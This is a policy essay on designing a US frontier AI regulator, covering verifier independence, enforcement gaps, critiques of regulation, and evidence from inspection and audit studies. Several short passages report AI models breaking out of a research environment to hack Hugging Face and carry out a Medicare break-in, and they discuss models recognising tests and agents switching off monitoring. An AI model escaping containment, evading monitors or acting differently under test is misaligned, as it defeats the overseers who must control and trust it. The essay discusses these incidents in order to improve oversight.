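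The bill's test for "good enough" is loose, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 0.5% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe has an expected loss of $50 billion. If its expected benefits are $100 billion, it passes even without the $2 billion safeguard from the earlier example, which would be worth $10 billion to society. The under secretary could close this gap by requiring such safeguards in the minimum standards.

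The bill also leaves a gap in enforcement, because it sets no specific fine for ignoring a verifier's recommendations. A company would face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire a verifier or give it access, or for breaking its own framework. The bill requires the under secretary to write rules about when corrective action is mandatory, so whether companies must act on recommendations would depend largely on those rules.

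The duty to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after the under secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take a client. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin, and the largest developers would be subject only to annual audits. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would report each year on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

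A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The verifier would have no power to stop a model, but the secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The first order would take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

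The company could not go to court until the secretary issued a final order, except to raise constitutional claims. ARI's version would require officials to go to a judge after 72 hours. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so officials could arguably act on a serious risk well before a disaster was close. These provisions give the government a lot of power for a private-verifier scheme.

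The bill would also bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That partly answers Beier and MacCarthy's worry that a president could bypass a new law with export controls, but it would not help if the administration gave another reason, such as keeping the technology away from foreign users.

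States could no longer impose new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The June draft would have frozen state laws for three years, but this ban has no end date. Lawyers would probably argue about whether California's existing rules count as "new". States could still apply general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect children, and their attorneys general could sue developers for federal fines. Ordinary lawsuits for damages could also continue.

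OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's own June 2026 blueprint was weaker in one important respect, because it would let a government evaluator test models but not block them. The British institute has roughly the same role today.

### When the examined company pays

The industry would fund Hassabis's standards body, and under the FRONTIER Act each developer would choose and pay its own auditor and verifier. An examiner whose income depends on a company has a reason to be lenient with it.

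The closest comparison is with credit-rating agencies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that bundled mortgages into securities paid an agency to rate them, and could switch to another if the agency was too strict. Agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

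The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few customers. If three verifiers shared the four developers named in the Great American AI Act coverage, two of the verifiers would have only one client each. Suppose each client pays $20 million a year, and a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing that client. Honesty would then cost the verifier an average of $6 million a year. If the government revoked the licence of any verifier caught writing a dishonest report, a verifier with one client would risk $20 million a year, so honesty would pay only if the chance of getting caught were above 30%. A verifier with three such clients would risk $60 million, so the chance would only need to be above 10%.

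The FRONTIER Act has some protections of this kind. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to document problems. The under secretary could also order another assessment to check the findings. Payments to the annual auditor could not depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other, but the company could still hire a different auditor the next year.

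The bill would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The reason is practical, since one large claim would bankrupt a verifier and the risk might keep others out of the market. But the immunity would leave almost no one except the government able to punish a careless verifier. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the bill a meaningful step but argued that oversight would start too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

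One reply is to give the public a majority on the board. FINRA's board has more public governors than industry ones. Hassabis could easily add such a rule to the standards body, but it would do little for separate verifiers competing for clients. The Council on Foreign Relations also warns of "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests change and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

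The Council's analysis proposes going further by keeping AI companies' money away from the people who decide what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry would instead pay for shared testing equipment and software that any evaluator could use. The separation makes sense because even an honest examiner can't do much with a standard that is too easy to pass. It would also help abroad, because the Council expects allied governments to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards.

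Another reply is to stop developers from choosing their examiners. A government office could assign verifiers, by lottery if necessary. In the final phase of ARI's proposal, the regulator would choose one of the two verifiers for each area. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would assign agencies to certain securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and issuers still generally choose who rates them.

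Fees could also go into a common pool, as ARI proposes. Each developer would pay a compulsory charge, perhaps based on its revenue or computing power. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat supports combining the two ideas. Auditors reported more truthfully when researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and made some other changes. The FRONTIER Act does neither, but Congress could add both without changing much else.

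Pooling fees and assigning verifiers would not remove every conflict of interest, because the field is small and an examiner may have worked for a developer or hope to do so later. These changes also would not guarantee access, and the Council notes that companies now grant it at their own discretion for each release. The FRONTIER Act would make access compulsory, but a body with access to every leading developer would also attract foreign spies.

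Under any of these designs, the government would still need its own experts to decide which verifiers to license, recognise weak tests and know when to order a second assessment. It would need fewer experts than an agency that examined every model itself, but they would have to be about as skilled.

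## The case against creating a dedicated regulator

People oppose a dedicated regulator for conflicting reasons. Some think that existing agencies, courts and competition can deal with the dangers of frontier AI, and that a new body would slow American AI and protect the companies that already lead. Others think that development should stop, and that a regulator would make it easier to continue.

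### Existing agencies and courts

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, urged Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommended that existing agencies supervise AI in the fields they already know, alongside industry-led standards. National security agencies would learn enough about frontier models to plan for their dangers, but the framework did not recommend any power to stop a model.

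Relying on existing agencies works best when the harm depends on how people use a model. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, approved its first AI medical device in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024, according to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024). The paper, written mostly by lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, identifies at least eight federal agencies with some authority over AI. It advises against adding an "AI superregulator", which would overlap with those agencies while knowing less about medicine, finance or employment, and might hire away their few AI experts.

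That objection is weaker against a body that covers only frontier developers, since it could leave hiring software and medical devices to other agencies. Existing agencies also have little reason to examine a model still in development. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). No American agency was responsible for deciding whether the pause was long enough.

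David Sacks, who was the White House AI czar until March and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, would rely more on the courts. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline developers. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop seeking an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

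As Shavell showed, liability works poorly when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. The White House framework would weaken liability further by barring states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. American product liability is mostly state law, so if courts read "penalize" broadly, the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack might have no claim against the developer.

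Constantin compares Sacks's position with that of the European Union, where software makers will face strict liability from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a victim must show that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. However, the EU is adding this liability to the AI Act, so it will use both liability and regulation.

The framework would also stop states from regulating AI development. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but proposes no safety duties for frontier developers. If Congress followed it exactly, developers would have fewer binding duties than they have now under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

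### Who would benefit

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Sacks uses the term for a company's campaign to get rules that its competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The following March, in a podcast quoted by the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026), he objected to a "permissioning regime in Washington" for chips and models. When Amodei proposed stronger government powers in November, Sacks replied that big developers could absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

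If the rules apply to everyone, compliance could take a far larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's, which supports Sacks's argument. Suppose compliance costs each company $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, so it would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on compliance. A startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%.

Amodei's answer is to exempt startups. Kahn quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors, usually by setting a threshold for revenue or training costs. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require private verifiers only for developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Compliance at $20 million a year would add 0.6% to that minimum over the same period, so the cost of computing power would keep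 out far more competitors than the cost of compliance.

Delay could damage competition more than fees. A challenger with one model has little else to sell while it waits for approval, whereas an established company can keep selling its previous model. Exemptions also have a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that users can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

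Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains probably find it easier to comply. The comparison slightly favors regulation, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. His other example, the car industry, is more similar to frontier AI. It is fairly concentrated, but Kahn thinks regulation is not the main reason.

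The dangers of AI could justify regulation even if Anthropic wants to hold back its rivals. Noah (2026) argued in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to design it. On that view, the risk of capture is a reason to keep developers from drafting the rules.

Sacks also warned in August that "a DMV for AI", named after the offices where American drivers queue for licences, would create long waits and handicap the United States against China. Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content. But those rules do not make developers wait before releasing a frontier model, so they are weak evidence of how far an approval process would set a country back. The length of the wait matters more. A country several months ahead could keep its lead through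 a 30-day review, but would probably lose it if the review took a year.

### Why officials might refuse too much

Long waits could develop even if the officials were honest and competent. If officials approve a model that causes a disaster, journalists and congressional committees will want to know who approved it. But if they refuse a model that would have helped scientists find a cure, the patients who die never learn that it could have saved them. The safest choice for an official is therefore to refuse or ask for another test. The economists Milton and Rose Friedman made this argument about the FDA in 1980, and critics of regulation often cite the slow growth of American nuclear power as well.

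Suppose a model has expected benefits B and a chance p of causing harm L. On average, society gains from its release if B exceeds pL. But an official who gets k times as much blame for a dollar of harm as credit for a dollar of benefit will approve the model only if B exceeds k × pL. The model in the earlier example had expected benefits of $100 billion and an expected loss of $50 billion. If k is 10, the expected benefits would have to exceed $500 billion, so the official would refuse it.

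Some extra caution is reasonable, because a delay usually only postpones the benefits, while nobody can undo a catastrophe. Officials also face pressure to approve products. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 to 10.1 months for standard applications by 2018. Guha and colleagues note that the agency may have saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence. AI developers can apply pressure more easily than future patients can, because they know which product the government has blocked and can afford lobbyists.

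The argument applies mainly to licensing. Under a system like ARI's, a developer can go ahead unless officials intervene, so an official who is too timid to act leaves the model in use.

Governments can also overreact without a dedicated regulator. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most capable models. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours. Partly because of this, the British government began assessing how losing access to American models would affect its economy, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarises. A specialised agency with published procedures might have found a narrower restriction.

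### The limits of the usual tools

To approve safe models and stop dangerous ones, a regulator needs a way to tell them apart. Guha and colleagues examined whether complying with disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing rules would reduce the harms those rules were meant to prevent, and whether it would damage other public goals, such as competition. They found serious problems with all four kinds of rule.

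Disclosure rules fail if companies can't produce the information. A law could require developers to mark all AI-generated text, for example, but experts dispute whether anyone can do this reliably. Registration thresholds may not match how dangerous a model is. The paperwork could also discourage independent researchers, who supply much of what officials know about AI models.

Licensing is harder still because it needs a standard for passing. Engineers can design a crash test to imitate common road accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Developers also update their models often, and the regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence. If small models keep catching up with large ones, the number of models that need licences could grow beyond what the agency can handle. Audits can be effective, but they are expensive, and AI auditing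 is not yet an established profession with agreed standards.

Some of these problems are less serious for rules about catastrophic risks. Examiners don't have to anticipate every use of a model to test whether it can break into a computer network. A threshold based on computing power will also usually cover the first developer to reach a dangerous new capability, because that tends to take an enormous training run. But it may miss developers who reproduce the capability with less computing power a year later.

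Guha and colleagues also questioned how much AI adds to the danger of biological weapons. They found that the answers MIT students got from chatbots in 2023 were substantially similar to information on Wikipedia. They suggested that inspecting laboratories and the companies that make DNA to order might do more good. Those inspections would be useful whatever happens with AI, but a comparison based on 2023 chatbots is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The evidence on cybersecurity is more recent. In August, OpenAI said that its unreleased Astra model posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk under the company's own safety framework.

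The paper still supports oversight of developers through incident reporting and independent audits. It also supports a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a summary of an earlier draft, warned that a licensing system would take months or years to establish. That delay is a reason for doubt if the dangers are far off, but a reason to start early if they are close. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a similar point about Amodei's earlier preference for transparency laws, which would give governments evidence for stricter rules later. If powerful AI is only a year or two away, as Amodei expected, governments may not have time for both steps.

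### A referee that rewards the safest models

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, agrees that current tests are too unreliable to support ordinary regulation. In *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Liccardo (2026) announced a bill that would have the government compare models and reward the safest. CAISI would define the industry's best practices for each type of risk, such as cybersecurity, and identify the frontier models that met them. The bill would protect the developers of those models from liability under state law for that type of risk. When one company improved its safety, CAISI would raise the standard, and the others would have to catch up to keep their protection.

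The attraction is that developers don't have to wait for permission and nobody has to write a fixed standard for a technology that keeps changing. But comparing models also requires tests, and tests that can't show a model is safe may not be able to show that it is safer than another. CAISI could more easily compare companies' practices, such as how well they protect their model weights.

Even the best practice in a careless industry may be poor, but the safest developer would still earn the protection. As with Ball's certificates, it would then have little financial reason to reduce the danger further, at least until a rival did.

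Liccardo's reward also depends on the states, because protection from state liability is valuable only if developers have reason to fear that liability. If Congress adopted the White House framework, which would remove much of the states' power over developers, companies would have less reason to compete for CAISI's approval.

CAISI would need a much larger budget for this work. The draft Great American AI Act would have given it $100 million a year to set standards and oversee private auditors. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* notes that the draft would not create a new agency "per se" or give any federal agency a veto over releases. This design let its sponsors expand federal oversight without openly contradicting the White House framework. The FRONTIER Act later went further by letting the commerce secretary suspend a model.

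### Preparing everyone else

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put less weight on controlling developers. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. For example, hospitals could repair software flaws faster, and health agencies could get better at detecting outbreaks.

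*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It warns that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). AI's main harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality, and restricting AI to a few approved companies could make those worse.

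Kapoor and colleagues think institutions need serious reform, and criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also want to know how to make drug trials faster, since better AI will not cure many diseases if the trials still take years. They favour "a broad portfolio of defenses", which could include a frontier regulator, so their argument is mainly about where governments should put their effort.

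Resilience is especially useful against foreign models, stolen models and models with published weights, because an American regulator cannot recall them. It is less useful against a disaster from which society could not recover. It also depends on warning, because software companies need to know what the next model can do before attackers have it, and at first only the developer knows. Early access under the June executive order helps, but it is voluntary, and a regulator could make it compulsory.

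People also disagree about how much time there is to prepare. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that better governance is urgent, and suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will take longer to change how they work. They are also testing whether AI can do open-ended AI research, and in the first round, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. If agents start to pass such tests, models could improve faster than hospitals and power companies can prepare, which would strengthen the case for slowing developers down.

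### If development should stop

For people who want to stop AI development entirely, a regulator could be worse than having none. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine that pausing development was not enough and that "We Need to Shut It All Down". VandeHei and Allen report that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic now want to stop training new models entirely.

If nobody knows how to control AI that is more capable than humans, no safety standard can be good enough, and a licence is permission to risk other people's lives. A licensed developer can tell critics that it obeys the law, and the public may trust the developer too much. Legislators can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem. The agency's staff would also have a reason to keep the industry going, because their jobs would depend on it.

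Rules could also displace real safety work, according to the forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. In one story in the post, a safety researcher named Alice is worried about a model that has passed the standard checks. Her manager tells her that part of her job is to make sure the model passes the legal standards, even though everyone at the company knows those standards are out of date. A regulator could reduce this problem by examining how well a company looks for new dangers, as well as whether its models pass the existing tests.

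But a ban would need a public body to enforce it. Yudkowsky's own essay called for governments to track sales of advanced chips and limit the computing power that anyone may use for training. Enforcing those rules would require keeping records and inspecting data centres, which ControlAI's proposed regulator would do.

Regulation can also lead to a ban. The US Environmental Protection Agency began reducing the lead in petrol in the 1970s, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. People kept breathing the fumes for more than 20 years in between, so the example offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks AI development has to stop soon.

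The objection also assumes that a ban is a realistic alternative. VandeHei and Allen point out that Congress had passed no new law 11 weeks after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down. While a ban remains this unlikely, a regulator would mostly replace a system with few rules. A serious accident might briefly make a ban possible, but a weak law could then satisfy Congress without stopping anything. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme, which no model has to pass, would carry more of that risk than a regulator with the power to stop training.

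## What inspections, audits and licences have changed in other industries

The case for a frontier AI regulator assumes that official checks change what companies do. Economists have tested that assumption on factories, banks and drug companies. The main difficulty is that inspectors usually visit workplaces that already have problems, so inspected workplaces have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look harmful. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, even without a visit, so inspections can seem more effective than they are. The best studies avoid both problems by using randomly assigned inspections or auditors.

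### Workplace inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 that the agency had not picked, matching each with one in the same industry and part of the state that had about as many employees.

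Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) estimated very roughly that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs, lost production and lost earnings over those five years.

The inspections do not seem to have put firms out of business, since 4.4% of inspected firms had disappeared by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others. The researchers also found no loss of jobs, pay or sales, but their estimate for sales is consistent with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

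The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims because companies' own injury logs can mislead. Inspectors often order a company to keep better records, so its log may show more injuries after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled.

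Levine compared the study to a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor reviewed the paper, called it "nonexperimental" and rated its evidence as moderate. Cal/OSHA had chosen firms to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the full list of firms it chose from, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. Because inspectors had some discretion, some comparison firms may have been on the inspection list but not inspected. The department still thought inspections explained at least part of the improvement.

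The same team later studied a larger federal programme in which OSHA used a true lottery to pick from workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. The study covered 13,251 of these workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, serious injuries fell by 3% at the workplaces the lottery picked. Inspectors reached only about 80% of those, so the effect of an actual visit was about 4%. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% cut-off.

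The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reported a larger reduction of 9% in serious injuries over five years. Some of the difference probably comes from the longer period. The 4% figure is also probably too low, because within three years inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery. But the researchers had committed in advance to the analysis that produced the 3% and 4% figures, which makes them harder to dismiss as the result of a lucky choice of method.

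Even the 9% may understate what a regulator achieves. The two studies measure the effect of one more inspection in places where the rules already apply and an inspector could turn up at any time, so neither measures how much more careful firms are because they might be inspected. A new AI regulator would introduce both the inspections and the threat of them.

### Auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many plants that could cause heavy pollution must have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, as AI developers would under the FRONTIER Act. As safeguards, an audit firm may not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state regulator can disqualify an auditor who files a false report.

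*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system had largely failed. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements, since plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. When independent engineers measured the same plants, 59% of the readings were over the limit.

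Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for a new system that ran for two years. Each of these plants got an auditor by lottery, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

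Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's reading met the standard, though they were still not completely honest. Before the change, auditors often reported a false reading just below the limit, to show compliance without attracting attention. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings | Independent readings |
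|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Got an auditor by lottery, paid from the fund | 39% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the new system.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because they released less pollution into the water. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were real.

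The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties from a truthful report. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

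The experiment tested all the changes together, so nobody knows how well central payment would work without the repeat measurements. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonuses began, which hints that the bonuses had an effect. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who check the auditors might start colluding with them. Still, the results impressed the regulator, which was changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, a research funder that helped pay for the experiment.

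### Why extra inspections did so little

Members of the same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time. They doubled how often the regulator's own staff inspected some plants, and chose the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The plants complied only slightly more often.

The penalties explain much of why better audits reduced pollution while doubling the number of inspections barely did. At the rates above, one more visit to a plant slightly over the limit adds less than a 10% chance of a severe penalty, while one more visit to one of the worst plants adds more than 70%. Inspectors already had some idea which plants were the worst. They visited half of the plants less than once a year, and the ones they expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year. The extra visits were made at random and found fewer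 extreme violators, so they mostly reached plants with little risk of a severe penalty.

The researchers modelled how the regulator chose its inspections. In their simulations, those inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Johnson and colleagues similarly concluded that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries in American workplaces by choosing its targets better.

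The audit reform gave the regulator reliable information about the plants it was willing to punish, which the extra visits mostly did not provide. Changing who pays the auditor helps because it makes reports more truthful. More inspections help if they reach serious offenders that the regulator does not already know about. Inspectors in Gujarat still missed a lot, and Duflo and colleagues estimated that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

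### Closer supervision of banks

Large banks are a better comparison for AI developers than factories are, because large banks are fewer and the main danger is a rare failure that hurts everyone else. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses a quirk in how the Federal Reserve supervises banks. The Fed divides the country into 12 districts, and its examiners spend extra time on the largest banks in each one. A bank with small neighbours therefore gets more attention than a similar bank in a district with many larger banks.

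The banks that got more attention from supervisors had 15–25% fewer problem loans relative to their size, and their earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. They did not grow significantly more slowly or make less profit. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with an estimated 9–10% fall in earnings volatility.

These banks were not assigned at random, and the districts may differ in ways the researchers could not see. The researchers also work for the New York Fed, which supervises banks, so they have a mild version of the Gujarat auditors' conflict of interest. But Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, describes studies that used other methods and also found steadier income at banks under closer supervision. Some compared banks at different distances from their supervisors' offices, and others looked at what happened when the size threshold for certain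 reviews changed.

Large banks fail too rarely for anyone to measure directly whether supervision prevents failures, so Hirtle and colleagues measured bad loans and volatile earnings instead. These are sensible substitutes, since bad loans often cause banks to fail. A researcher studying AI catastrophes would also need substitutes, but there are no past catastrophes to test them against.

### What drug approval cost

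The best-known estimate of the cost of making companies wait for approval comes from medicine. The FDA already reviewed the safety of new drugs before 1962. That year, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress passed a law that also required companies to show that their drugs worked.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) concluded that the 1962 drug law did more harm than good, because patients saved some money on useless drugs but lost much more as companies developed fewer useful ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. American companies introduced about 42 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

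The estimate was controversial. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the same journal. An essay hosted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says policymakers gave this and other attempts to evaluate the law an "exceedingly chilly reception". A weakness of the estimate is that new drugs might have become rarer even without the law, if scientists had already made the easier discoveries. Economists later compared the United States with Britain, which had different rules, to separate the two causes.

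The 5–10% figure is a poor guide to the cost of an AI licence, because it measures the cost of adding a test of usefulness to an existing safety review, whereas most proposals for AI licensing are about safety. Still, a licence could well discourage some useful models, as the drug law seems to have discouraged some useful drugs. Patients who can't get an approved drug also sometimes turn to untested treatments that the FDA does not control. Similarly, customers waiting for an American model might use a foreign one, or one with published weights and fewer safeguards.

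Economists can at least count the drugs that companies introduced before and after 1962. Anyone repeating Peltzman's calculation for AI could put a number on one side of the comparison but would have to guess the other, because nobody can count the catastrophes that an AI licence prevented.

### Few developers and no disasters

The federal inspection study shows that detecting a modest improvement takes a lot of data. The 4% fall in serious injuries amounted to 0.8 injuries per inspection, which implies about 20 serious injuries at each workplace over four years, or more than 200,000 across the sample. Even with that many injuries, the result just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

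Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, which makes it hard to test inspections with a randomised trial. If a government picked two of four developers at random for intensive inspection, they would turn out to be the two safest by chance one time in six, because there are six ways to pick two from four. A comparison of their safety records with those of the other two therefore could not meet the 5% standard for statistical significance, however well the inspections worked. If three of six developers were inspected, the best possible result would only just meet it, because there are 20 ways to pick three from six.

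Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens does not help much either. If each developer has a chance p of causing one in any year, the chance of none in n developer-years is (1 − p)^n. Four developers that go three years without a catastrophe have a clean record of 12 developer-years. That record would still occur 5% of the time if p were as high as 22%, so it rules out very little. To show with the same confidence that p was below 0.1%, the four developers would have to go about 750 years without a catastrophe.

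This calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same. But developers keep releasing more capable models, so a clean record with last year's models is weak evidence about the next ones. Several years without incident would therefore not prove that a regulator had worked or that it was unnecessary.

The studies are more useful for deciding how to set up oversight than for predicting how many disasters it would prevent. The Gujarat results are a reason to supplement ARI's common fund for paying verifiers with surprise checks by someone other than the verifier. The threat of losing a licence may not keep verifiers honest, since it did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. The price of an assessment would be a warning sign that is easy to check, because a verifier that charges less than the cost of the computing power for proper tests is probably not running them.

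AI is harder to audit than chimney emissions because honest experts can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, whereas engineers using the same equipment should get roughly the same pollution reading. Officials could fairly easily repeat a sample of a verifier's hacking tests, but would have more trouble repeating its judgements. Assigning a new verifier every year might also be a mistake, because it takes time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments in financial auditing for the same reason.

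Truthful reports are also not enough if a bad one has no consequences for the company. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were the ones that might otherwise have lost their electricity. The FRONTIER Act sets no specific fine for ignoring a verifier's recommendations, so better reports might have less effect than they did in Gujarat unless officials were willing to suspend models.

There are so few developers that a regulator could inspect all of them, but it would still have to choose which models, training runs and internal projects to look at. The evidence favours letting experienced inspectors follow their suspicions, but they should also make some random checks. OpenAI took eight weeks to notice the Medicare break-in, and until then perhaps nobody suspected the model responsible.

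Some checks would also have to be unannounced. Gujarat's plants knew the audit dates and could switch on their pollution controls for the day. An AI model that recognises a test creates a similar problem, even if its developer is not trying to cheat.

### Data that would test an AI regulator

A fair test would need to count events much more common than catastrophes. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, produce logs that researchers could use to count how often agents try to leave a test environment, switch off monitoring software or enter a system without permission. Researchers would also need the total number of tasks, since a developer whose agents do ten times as much work will have more incidents even if its models are no worse.

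Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents do one of these things in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and that closer oversight cuts the rate by 20%. Researchers would need about 3.5 million tasks with the extra oversight and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because tasks done by the same model tend to go wrong in similar ways. That test is still possible, whereas detecting a 20% reduction in catastrophes that happen once in 100 developer-years would take about 35,000 developer-years in each group.

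There are too few AI companies to compare with one another, but a regulator could randomly assign projects within a company. It could choose half of a developer's internal projects by lottery for outside monitoring in the first six months and add the rest later. If monitoring some projects made engineers more careful on the others too, the study would understate the benefit.

Independent reviewers should also count incidents, because stricter reporting rules would probably raise the number developers report at first, as better record-keeping did with factory injuries. The reviewers should read a random sample of logs from both groups, under the same instructions. Comparing their findings with the developer's reports would show whether those reports were honest, and comparing their findings between the two groups would show whether the developer's models were behaving better.

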